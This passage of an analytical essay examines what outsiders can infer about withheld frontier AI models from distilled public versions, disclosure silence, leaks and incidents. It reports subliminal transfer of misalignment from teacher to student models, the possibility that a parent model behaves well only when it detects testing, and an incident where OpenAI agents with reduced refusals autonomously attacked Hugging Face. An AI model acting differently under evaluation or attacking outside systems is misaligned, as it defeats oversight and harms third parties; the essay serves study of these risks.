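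This forecast is based on incentives, and events in late 2026 support only part of it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon after shelving its predecessor, and Anthropic released new public models in September and November. But Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic was withholding some newer models from general release until its misuse filters improved, which widens the access gap.

Anthropic's other delay works in the opposite direction. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) set out voluntary measures for the company. Tech Trenches reports that they included moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. A later start postpones the next internal advance and gives public models time to catch up. But as Tech Trenches points out, outsiders never saw the original schedule. They also cannot check when training begins, so they have only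 the company's word that the delay is narrowing the gap.

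## What a smaller public model reveals about the larger withheld one

Most outsiders cannot test a withheld model, so they test a public one and reason from it to the other. This seems safest when the public model is a derivative of the withheld one. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Outsiders have tested the derivative and know what it can do.
2. The derivative resembles its parent, the stronger model from which the developer made it.
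3. Therefore outsiders know what dangers the parent poses.

The first premise can fail because a test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do. If the public version refuses to write attack code, the testers learn how well its refusals work but little about how well it could write the code. They may also use too little computing power or never try the task that matters.

Outsiders cannot check the second premise without access to the parent. They usually have only the developer's word, perhaps a true statement that the derivative scores almost as well on some benchmark. People then infer that the derivative also nearly matches the parent on other capabilities that nobody measured. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls this the "retention assumption". The inference does not follow, because distillation makes the derivative match the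 parent on whatever the developer observes during training and only loosely constrains everything else.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if similar models pose similar dangers. But on long tasks, a modest difference in reliability can mean that one model often completes an attack while the other almost never does.

### What distillation passes on

In classic distillation, the teacher model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the student model learns to reproduce those probabilities. The probabilities carry more information than the right answer alone because they also show which wrong answers the teacher rated nearly as likely. With reasoning models, developers often train the student on the teacher's written-out solutions instead.

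A model can gain new abilities by training on a teacher model's written-out solutions, which is called distillation. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. A distilled model solved consistently more problems than its base model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, did not produce this gain. The distilled model had learned ways of reasoning from its teacher that it would not have found by itself.

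However, these gains do not always carry over to other problems. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested distilled reasoning models on versions of a simple problem with the same structure. The models did far better than ordinary language models, but their success rates still varied widely between versions. *DocPuzzle* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, found no significant difference between a 32-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 and a comparable model without that training. A distilled model can therefore match its parent on contest mathematics but fall far short of it on long documents.

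The student's size also matters. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that models with 3 billion weights or fewer did not consistently benefit from a strong teacher's long solutions, and did better with shorter, simpler ones. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) gives a formula that predicts the student's error from its size, the amount of training text and the teacher's error. A student with unlimited size and training would match its teacher. For a student of fixed size and training, a better teacher helps up to a point, after which further improvement makes the student worse. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a larger training budget changes which teacher is best.

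This "capacity gap" makes it harder to infer a teacher's strength from its student. If the student's score rises and then falls as the teacher improves, a moderate teacher and a much stronger one can produce equally good students, so outsiders cannot determine from the score alone which teacher the student had. The formula comes from experiments on pretraining with ordinary web text, so its exact shape may differ for reasoning models.

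Wang's review lists other properties that a student can lose while keeping its headline score, including knowing when it is likely to be wrong, coping with unusual inputs, recovering from its own mistakes and choosing good evidence. In one study of distilled code models that Wang cites, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' under adversarial attack, and accuracy tests missed differences of up to 62% between the students' and teachers' behaviour. Recovery from mistakes is especially relevant here because long hacking operations and research projects depend on it, and benchmarks of short questions barely measure it.

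A developer can also leave abilities out on purpose. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used "unlearning" methods to suppress its Korean. The suppression looked nearly perfect, but a little more training on Korean text quickly restored the ability. The researchers then distilled the suppressed model by training a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate it. The new network retained the English ability but learned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed model had, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. They got similar results when they removed multiplication and division from a model while keeping addition and subtraction.

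This is a promising way for a developer to make a public model safer, but the more thoroughly the developer removes a danger from the public model, the less outsiders can learn from it about that danger in the parent. They could try to retrain such a derivative for a dangerous skill, fail, and reasonably conclude that the skill is absent, even though the parent still has it and needs only a little retraining to show it.

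### Long tasks and sudden abilities

Some tasks require many correct steps in a row. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing *n* steps is *p*ⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to one half after about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after about 693. Two models with these accuracies would look nearly identical on a test of single steps, but the second could complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

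*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this argument to explain how steady or even slowing gains on short questions can produce rapid growth in the length of tasks that models complete. The main qualification, which the paper also gives, is that real models' accuracy varies from step to step and they sometimes correct their own mistakes. The simple formula can therefore be wrong in either direction for a particular model.

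In this hypothetical example, a model's chance of completing a task of length *t* is 1/(1 + *t*/*h*), where *h* is its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The public derivative has a horizon of 10 hours. The parent is six months ahead, and horizons double every four months, so the parent's horizon is 10 × 2^1.5, or about 28 hours. An attack has five stages, each of which would take a skilled human 20 hours, and the model must complete all five.

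| | Derivative (*h* = 10 hours) | Parent (*h* = 28 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| One 1-hour task | 91% | 97% |
| One 20-hour task | 33% | 58% |
| Five 20-hour tasks in a row | 0.4% | 7% |
| At least one full success in 50 attempts at all five | 19% | 97% |

On one-hour tasks, the two models look almost equally good, but on the full attack, the parent succeeds about 16 times as often. Testers who ran the derivative through the attack 100 times would have about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it succeed, and might report that the ability did not exist. Someone who stole the parent and made 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

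These results depend on the shape of the curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured the model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. The formula above would put the 80% horizon at about 72 minutes, so this model's success rate declined earlier and more gradually than the formula assumes. Raising *t*/*h* to the power 0.58 fits both measurements. With that change, the chances of completing the full attack are about 1% and 5%, and the parent's advantage shrinks from 16 times to about 5 times. The calculation also assumes that success at one stage does not affect the next. If a model tends to fail at the same kind of problem every time, extra attempts help less.

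A jump of this kind occurred between a public model and a withheld one in 2026. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into working attacks, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When the company repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, that model produced 181. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Nothing shows that Opus 4.6 is a derivative of Mythos Preview, so this is not a direct test of the inference, but it does show that a near-zero score on one model may reveal little about a stronger one.

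### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers face a related problem before an expensive training run, when they want to know how a large model will turn out but can afford to train only small ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes how developers use small models to choose the data mix and settings for the large run. This often works, partly because the small experiments only have to rank the options correctly, not predict what the finished model will be able to do.

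Researchers can also predict a large model's average error on text fairly well from small models trained in the same way. Predicting its performance on particular tasks is much harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable relationship in most cases. Performance jumped suddenly on some tasks, rose and then fell on others, and followed no trend on still others. Changing the training or test text could alter the pattern. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a later review, cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Choosing a better metric removes some of the irregularity, but not all.

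The review also describes a more hopeful pattern, which it calls "perplexity-capability correspondence". Models that predict text equally well have the same capabilities, even ones nobody could have named beforehand. If this holds, outsiders who learned a withheld model's perplexity could study a public model with the same score. But no public model matches the score of a withheld model at the frontier. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* says it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

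Perplexity also leaves out the effects of later training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that models trained with similar amounts of computing differ widely in ability, because later training brings out abilities that pretraining left dormant.

Outsiders are also less able than the developer to estimate the larger model's performance. The developer trains a series of models by one method and can fit a curve to their results. An outsider typically has only one derivative and does not know its size, its training budget, or how much larger the parent is. Because the derivative learned from the parent's outputs, its performance also does not fall on the curve for models trained in the ordinary way.

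### Whether good behaviour carries over

If a public model is honest and follows instructions, that is not reliable evidence that the larger model it was derived from behaves the same way. It would be if a teacher model's bad traits always showed up in its students, but recent experiments show that traits sometimes pass on in surprising ways and sometimes don't pass on at all.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. Training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from 12% to more than 60%, although the training data contained only digits and punctuation. The researchers call this "subliminal learning".

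They repeated the experiment with a *misaligned* teacher, meaning one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers want. They had made it by training GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it hostile in unrelated conversations. The team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to harmless questions about 10% of the time. Another student was trained on the teacher's solutions to school mathematics problems, after the team had filtered out wrong answers and anything suspicious. It gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time. The rate was below 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

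A small public model may not reveal that its withheld parent is misaligned, because the hidden transfer worked only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano have different starting points, and GPT-4.1 did not reliably pass its preferences to them. If a developer builds a small public model from a new network, that model may not inherit the parent's hidden traits. Even when a student has inherited misalignment, a short test can miss it. If 10% of the student's answers are harmful, 20 answers in a row would all be harmless about 12% of the time.

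Later studies disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small added component. The transfer was strongest when this component was of moderate size, and it disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one experiment, a student that had learned a preference for wolves named them 50% of the time when given the same opening instruction as in training, but only 13% of the time without an instruction, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues used small downloadable models. They could not check whether the same explanation covers the results for GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

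Other experiments suggest broader transfer. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) kept a misaligned teacher fixed and varied which model wrote the harmless training material. Transfer was strongest when the material came from the teacher's own model family, but was still substantial with other families. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) links the effect to the amount of data. This may matter for commercial distillation, which can use far more than the roughly 10,000 examples in each of Cloud and colleagues' main experiments.

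A derivative might also behave better than its parent for simpler reasons. Developers filter the parent's outputs before training on them. In the mathematics experiment, the filter removed 56% of the misaligned teacher's solutions, compared with 12% and 23% for the two well-behaved teachers. The developer may then give the public model extra safety training that a staff-only model doesn't get. Some misbehaviour also requires skill. OpenAI expects models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated. A parent that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests, while a derivative that can't tell them apart behaves the same way in both.

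Bad behaviour in a derivative is more informative about its parent than good behaviour, because a bad trait has several chances to disappear between the two. Finding one is a reason to examine the parent, but it doesn't prove that the parent shares the trait, since distillation can itself damage safeguards. Wang notes that a distilled model may keep its parent's style of refusing while becoming easier to trick.

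### What a floor is worth

Testing a public model establishes a minimum for the capabilities available to the company as a whole, which can always use that model itself. This is a reason to test public models, but the minimum holds less strictly for the particular withheld model from which a public one was derived. As Cloud and colleagues point out, students sometimes outperform their teachers. A small model trained intensively to solve chess problems, for example, might beat the general model that taught it.

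A lower bound on the withheld model's abilities is enough for some decisions. If a public model can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack, a government does not need to know how much better the withheld model is before requiring stronger protection for its weights. The lower bound also rises whenever someone finds a better way to use the public model. Rivals' public models can provide further evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that OpenAI's public GPT-5.5 was on par with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Outsiders could therefore study roughly that level of ability without access to Mythos Preview, though only in the areas the benchmarks covered.

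Tests of a derivative set only a lower limit on the parent's ability, so outsiders cannot use them to conclude that a withheld model is too weak to be dangerous. They can estimate the parent's ability by adding an assumed lag, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption. In the illustration above, a lag somewhere between zero and twelve months would put the parent's horizon anywhere from 10 to 80 hours. Narrowing that range takes information about the parent itself, either from direct tests, such as those run by evaluators with special access, or from whatever signs of the model outsiders can observe.

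## What outsiders infer from silence, leaks and indirect signs

When a developer says nothing about its best model, outsiders have to decide what the silence means. Economists have studied this problem since around 1980, usually in the case of a seller who knows more about a product than the buyer.

### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) both show that if buyers know a seller is holding something back, they should assume the worst, so the seller does best to disclose everything. In Milgrom's model, the salesman can conceal facts about his product or describe them vaguely, but he cannot lie, perhaps because buyers can test the product or the law forbids false advertising.

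Suppose five developers have models with ECI scores of 150, 155, 160, 165 and 170. Outsiders know the five scores but not which developer has which. Each developer wants to look strong and can either publish its verified score or say nothing.

1. If all five say nothing, outsiders assume the average, 160, for each. The developers at 165 and 170 do better by publishing.
2. The three silent developers now average 155, so the one at 160 publishes.
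3. The remaining two average 152.5, so the one at 155 publishes.
4. Only the developer at 150 is still silent, and everyone can work out its score.

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Milgrom's reasoning also covers vague statements. A buyer who hears that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard can infer that it does not exceed it by much, because the salesman would otherwise have named a higher standard. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the pace of its research. A sceptic could have guessed by the same reasoning that the true figure was just below two, because a lower limit would have been more reassuring. Brinsa says the private report did put the figure just below two.

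Real audiences are often less sceptical. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information but withheld the unfavourable, so there was less disclosure than the full unravelling that the theory predicts. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. People who judge AI by its public models rarely get such feedback, and it may come months late, as it did with GPT-4.

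### When there may be nothing to disclose

Unravelling depends on buyers knowing when a seller is concealing something. Milgrom acknowledged that this was an extreme assumption, because it means buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examined why managers might still withhold information. Dye's central idea, as Smith explains in the Stanford lecture notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that a manager may have no information to disclose and cannot prove it.

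The earlier example changes if there are ten developers, two at each score, and one of each pair has not finished testing its model. These five have nothing to publish, and their models average 160. The developers that know they have 150 and 155 can now stay silent too, because outsiders cannot tell them apart from those five. The seven silent developers average (5 × 160 + 150 + 155) / 7, or about 158, so outsiders' estimate for the developer at 155 is about three points too high. The developers that know they have 160 or more still publish. Smith shows that the more likely a manager is to have nothing to report, the better the news that informed managers will withhold.

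Outsiders often cannot tell whether an AI developer has finished a new model, so a disappointing model looks the same to them as one still in training.

A developer may also want to look weaker than it is. A reputation for having the strongest model helps attract investors, customers and staff, but it may also attract thieves and regulators. A developer with nothing better than its public model would then like to prove it, but showing the models it has can't prove that it has no others. Suppose each developer's best public model scores 160, and half of the developers also have a withheld model that scores 170. If none of them comments, outsiders who know these proportions will estimate 165 for each developer, which is five points too high for half of them and five points too low for the rest.

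A company may also stay silent because disclosure is costly, even when everyone knows it has something to hide. Smith traces this explanation to Verrecchia's 1983 work and thinks it fits better than Dye's when managers clearly have the information. It also fits the largest AI companies, which nearly everyone assumes have a newer model. Smith adds that the cost depends on how rivals would respond. Announcing progress helps a company if it discourages rivals, but is costly if it encourages them to invest.

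Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, consider a company that does not know what its audience wants. For example, an investor may welcome news that would worry a regulator. These reactions differ most when the news is extreme, so a risk-averse company discloses middling news and withholds very good or very bad news. Bond and Zeng cite a study of business schools in which the top schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. The theory fits AI developers only loosely, because they usually face investors and regulators at the same time, but it gives a reason why both the weakest and the strongest developers might stay silent.

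### Indirect signs

Because silence is so ambiguous, outsiders look for other evidence. In his paper, Milgrom calls news neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, so neutral news should not change anyone's mind. A company's "no comment" is neutral if the company gives that answer to every question about unreleased models.

Many apparent signs of a hidden model barely change the probability that one exists. Suppose outsiders think there is a 50% chance that a company has a much stronger hidden model. If 90% of companies with such a model would buy more chips, but 80% of companies without one would too, news of a large purchase raises the probability only to 53%. A sign found in 90% of companies with a hidden model but only 1% of those without one would raise it from 50% to 99%.

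*Computing capacity* limits the size of model a company could have trained on its own machines. But outsiders seldom know how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers' requests, so a new data centre may only be there to serve more customers. Size is also a poor guide to ability. *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything*, a newsletter essay from January 2025, cites an estimate by Ege Erdil of Epoch AI that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about a tenth the size of GPT-4, although both beat it on benchmarks. Erdil warned that his figures could easily be off by a factor of two.

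*Spending* is even harder to interpret, because a disappointing training run can cost as much as a successful one. The same essay quotes a Bloomberg report from November 2024 about Claude 3.5 Opus, a model that Anthropic had trained but not released. The model did better than its predecessor, but by less than it should have given its size and cost, so an outsider who knew only the cost would have overestimated it.

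*Staff behaviour* can be better evidence, since some employees have used the hidden models. Mills quotes Anthropic's alignment lead, who wrote in September 2026 that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". This is good evidence that a senior insider was worried, but it doesn't show whether he was worried about a model the company already had or the next one, or how capable either was. Resignations and sudden changes of project are even more ambiguous, because people change jobs for many reasons.

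*Published results* are the strongest of these signs when outsiders can check them. Mills reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased research version of Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model. If the proof is correct, the mathematician and the model together did something nobody had managed before. Outsiders would still need to know how much the mathematician contributed, how many attempts failed and how much computing power the work took. They could also learn little from the proof about the model's ability in other areas, such as hacking.

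Missing publications can also be a sign of secret work, as they were for the Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942 that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. Outsiders can recognize this sign only if they know what a company would normally publish. AI companies already keep so much of their research private that outsiders can infer little from one more missing paper.

Leaks and incidents can reveal a hidden model more directly, because they expose the company's documents or the model's actions. In 2026, a leak and an incident each revealed an important unreleased model.

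### The Claude Mythos leak

On 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Fortune reported that the model existed. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) was based on a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, searchable data store. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, had separately found the material. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog, many of them unused images and banners.

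The software Anthropic used to publish its blog made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting, so the documents were exposed without a break-in. Anthropic blamed "human error", described the documents as early drafts, and closed public access to them after Fortune alerted it. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers and called the model "the most capable we've built to date".

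According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was larger than its Opus models and scored "dramatically higher" than Claude Opus 4.6 in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The company planned to give it to cyber defenders first. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports two versions of the post, identical except that one called the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Readers who saw only the names might have counted two hidden models instead of one.

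Anthropic confirmed that the model existed. Its capability was less certain, because the draft was promotional and the claims Fortune quoted included no figures. Anthropic's later Firefox experiment supported the claim about hacking.

The draft also described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic could compare Mythos with its own models and its rivals' public ones but, like other outsiders, presumably not with the models its rivals were withholding. According to The Decoder's article, OpenAI had already finished pretraining a model codenamed "Spud". Four weeks after the leak, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks.

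According to Amodei, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since February, so the leak came late in the period of secrecy. The leaked draft already had headings and a publication date. More people and systems handle information about a model as its launch approaches, so leaks are probably most common just before an announcement. A model that a company never plans to sell has no product page to leak, so the absence of leaks is weak evidence that no such model exists.

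Five days after the first story, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that Anthropic had also exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Two accidents in a week show that the company had trouble keeping some information private. Neither exposed a model's weights, which companies store separately from blog drafts and guard more closely.

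### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, a chain of disclosures began with the victim of an attack rather than the model's developer. Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable AI models and data, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it earlier that week. The company did not yet know whose agent it was.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the models responsible were its own GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills internally. The public learned from this disclosure that the unreleased model existed.

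Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported on 24 July that OpenAI had not explained how the two models worked together or whether its internal controls had failed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, asked for a detailed transcript. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for more information about how AI companies use their own models internally. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

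OpenAI published seven further points on 28 July, around the time Hugging Face released a 23-page report, which Fortune (2026) covered the next day. OpenAI now called the unreleased model an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never intended to release. It had since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 29 July it added that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings.

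The change in description matters to anyone estimating hidden progress. "Pre-release" suggests a product on its way to customers, so a reader on 21 July could reasonably have expected the model to go on sale soon, an inference that turned out to be wrong a week later. The announcement also revealed little about how far ahead the hidden model was. OpenAI said the model was more capable than Sol, but attributed the attack to a combination of models and did not say which had done what. OpenAI had also reduced both models' refusals for the test, so their success did not show what an ordinary customer could get Sol to do.

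Incidents are an uneven source of evidence because outsiders are most likely to hear about those that harm someone outside the company. If the models had stayed on OpenAI's own network, Hugging Face would have had nothing to report. Some laws now require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but those reports don't have to become public.

### The GPT-5 rumour

Outsiders can also believe in a hidden model that does not exist. The January 2025 essay *This Rumor About GPT-5 Changes Everything* proposed that OpenAI had built GPT-5 and was keeping it for internal use because that was worth more than selling it. The writer called this "pure speculation" and said no leak or insider had confirmed it.

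The essay's argument began with Anthropic, which many people had expected to release Claude 3.5 Opus in October 2024. The company released an improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. In December the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had successfully trained Opus and used it to generate training data for Sonnet. If so, Anthropic had distilled a large, expensive model into a cheaper one and withheld the large one. The essay argued that OpenAI had even more reason to do the same because it had far more users, so its improved but smaller models might have been distilled from a hidden GPT-5.

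Each step was plausible, but the conclusion depended on all of them being true. Anthropic had to have finished Opus and used it as a teacher, OpenAI had to have followed the same strategy, and OpenAI's teacher had to be a completed GPT-5. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

Later events make it unlikely that OpenAI had a finished GPT-5 in January 2025. In February, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that its next model would be GPT-4.5, known internally as Orion. GPT-5 would come later and combine several of the company's technologies, including its reasoning model o3. In April he postponed GPT-5 by a few months, partly because combining everything had proved harder than expected. OpenAI released it in August. This is the company's own account, but it fits the order of releases.

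The essay was right that OpenAI had stronger models than it was selling. OpenAI had already announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release the full model until April 2025, and it released GPT-4.5 at the end of February 2025. GPT-4.5 was large and expensive to run, much like the model the essay imagined, yet OpenAI offered it to customers. The access gap lasted months and involved different models from the one in the essay.

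The first part of the argument is also doubtful. Amodei wrote later in January 2025 that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet without using a larger or more expensive model. He may have meant the original June 2024 version, not the October update, so his statement does not fully refute SemiAnalysis.

OpenAI's silence could not have settled the matter either. Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2024), in *Strategic Disclosure with Fake and Real News*, extend Dye's model by adding public reports that may be true or false. They find that such reports lead managers to disclose less, and that a company's silence makes a favourable report less believable if the company would gladly have announced good news. But the GPT-5 rumour held that OpenAI wanted to hide its success, so believers expected silence. A denial would not have helped much, since OpenAI could have issued one even if it had a secret GPT-5.

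## How much security secrecy adds to withholding

A developer that wants to protect its strongest model can withhold it from customers and can also keep it secret. These measures work against different threats, though people often defend them together. A developer can withhold a model without keeping it secret, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

### What withholding protects against

RAND distinguished five settings where a company must protect a model's weights: training, research, internal use, service to customers over the internet, and installation on a customer's own machines. Withholding a model avoids the exposure from serving or installing it. This matters most against the strongest attackers. In 2024 RAND did not think that ready-made products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its outline of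 Level 5 exempts models in production use from full network isolation, because serving customers at that level would require equipment that nobody had yet developed.

The number of machines that hold the weights also matters. If each machine had a 0.1% chance of a break-in each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 1% with 10 machines and about 63% with 1,000. In practice the machines run the same software and usually share the same flaws, so the true figure for 1,000 machines would lie somewhere between 0.1% and 63%. Withholding a model helps mainly because outsiders can reach fewer of the machines. It helps less if staff use the model heavily, since internal use also takes many machines and gives many people some form of access.

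Customers can also copy part of a model's ability by distillation, without access to its weights. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

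That is only about 700 exchanges per account. RAND's defences against copying include a limit on queries from one set of credentials, but this does little against someone with thousands of accounts. According to Anthropic, one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests, and replaced each banned account with a new one.

MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic detected this campaign while it was still under way and released a new model before it ended. Within 24 hours of the release, MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. Copiers cannot query a withheld model, so withholding protects it from this kind of copying until release, except for any ability the developer passes on to a public model derived from it.

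Anthropic is the only source for these figures. It competes with the three companies, and it used the same post to argue for export controls on chips. It says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic did not measure how much the copying improved the companies' models.

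Withholding a model also prevents customers from misusing it, but only until they can get a similar one elsewhere. For Mythos Preview, this protection lasted sixteen days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5. After that, protecting the public from misuse of that level of hacking skill depended largely on OpenAI's safeguards.

None of these protections depends on secrecy, which has to be justified by what it adds to them.

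### Whether an unknown model attracts fewer attackers

The simplest argument for secrecy is that nobody tries to steal a model they have never heard of. Even states have to choose their targets. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report that repeats the institute's classification of attackers, the leading hacking states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year, with budgets of up to $10 million per operation. They can mount only a handful of the far costlier top-priority operations that Level 5 is meant to withstand. If an announcement turned a company from a routine target into a top priority, its weights would be in much greater danger.

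How much an announcement adds to the incentive to steal a model depends on what attackers already believed. If a thief values the model at *V* and thinks it exists with probability *p*, the expected prize is *pV*. An announcement raises that prize by about a ninth if *p* was 90%, but makes it five times as large if *p* was 20%. Secrecy about a model's existence therefore protects an obscure developer much more than a leading one, which nearly everyone assumes has something better than it sells. A leading company may gain more by hiding how good the model is. Thieves who read the claims about hacking in the leaked Mythos draft had a reason to raise *V*, even if they had long assumed that Anthropic had a new model.

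The most dangerous attackers are also the hardest to hide a model from. Delaney and Acharya write that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. An intelligence service can also bribe an employee, get its own candidate hired or tap a phone. If it succeeds, the company's silence hides the model from the public but not from the intelligence service. Silence is more likely to work against amateurs and ordinary criminals, whom good security can often stop anyway.

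Secrecy about the defences themselves is easier to justify. RAND's measures for Level 4 include identifying which details of the weight security system are sensitive. A company can keep those details confidential and still announce the model.

### Whether news of a capability speeds up rivals

Secrecy might also slow rivals who would never break in. Once they know that something is possible, they can spend money on it with less fear of failure. The best-studied example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, Cottier (2022) estimated that knowing about GPT-3 led Google and DeepMind to work on larger language models six months sooner. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

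GPT-3 may have had this effect partly because it came as a surprise. Cottier made three estimates of when experts would have expected such a model:

- The average trend in computing power pointed to 25 months after GPT-3's actual publication.
- The same trend, adjusted because leading models often run ahead of the average, pointed to 2 months after.
- A remark by a researcher at an AI safety laboratory suggested 12 months after.

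Cottier gave these estimates weights of 30%, 50% and 20%, so the overall delay is 0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or about 11 months. More than two thirds of that comes from the average trend. He thought this trend probably gave too late a date, because it predicts typical models rather than the most expensive ones. Without it, the weighted average is about five months.

People who worked in the field remember an effect, but not always a large one. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, told Cottier that colleagues had begun building larger language models before GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* dates the first model better than GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, to seven months after GPT-3's publication. Meta took 23 months to produce a comparable model whose weights it would share.

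An announcement alone would probably have had a smaller effect, because OpenAI also published a long technical paper on GPT-3 and later let people use the model. Cottier could not separate the paper's influence from that of inside knowledge or the excitement that followed. Much of that excitement came only after people began showing on Twitter what they could do with the model. Withholding a model may therefore dampen rivals' interest even when the developer announces that the model exists.

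OpenAI's video generator Sora is a closer parallel, because the company announced it in February 2024 but, as ForkLog notes, did not release it to the public until December. A timeline in Caixin Global's *Kuaishou Unveils a Rival to Sora That Produces Video From Text* (2024), which the outlet labels as AI-generated, lists three rival models in between: one backed by ByteDance in late March, one from Shengshu Technology in late April and Kuaishou's Kling in June. According to TechNode's *Kuaishou unveils Sora-like model, claims it can generate two-minute videos* (2024), Kuaishou said on Kling's website that the model used technology similar to Sora's.

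This sequence does not show that Sora's announcement caused the others. The ByteDance-backed model came about six weeks later, so its developers had almost certainly begun before they heard of Sora. Kuaishou had nearly four months, long enough to redirect a project or speed it up. OpenAI had also published an outline of Sora's design, so in this case too, competitors learned about the method as well as the capability.

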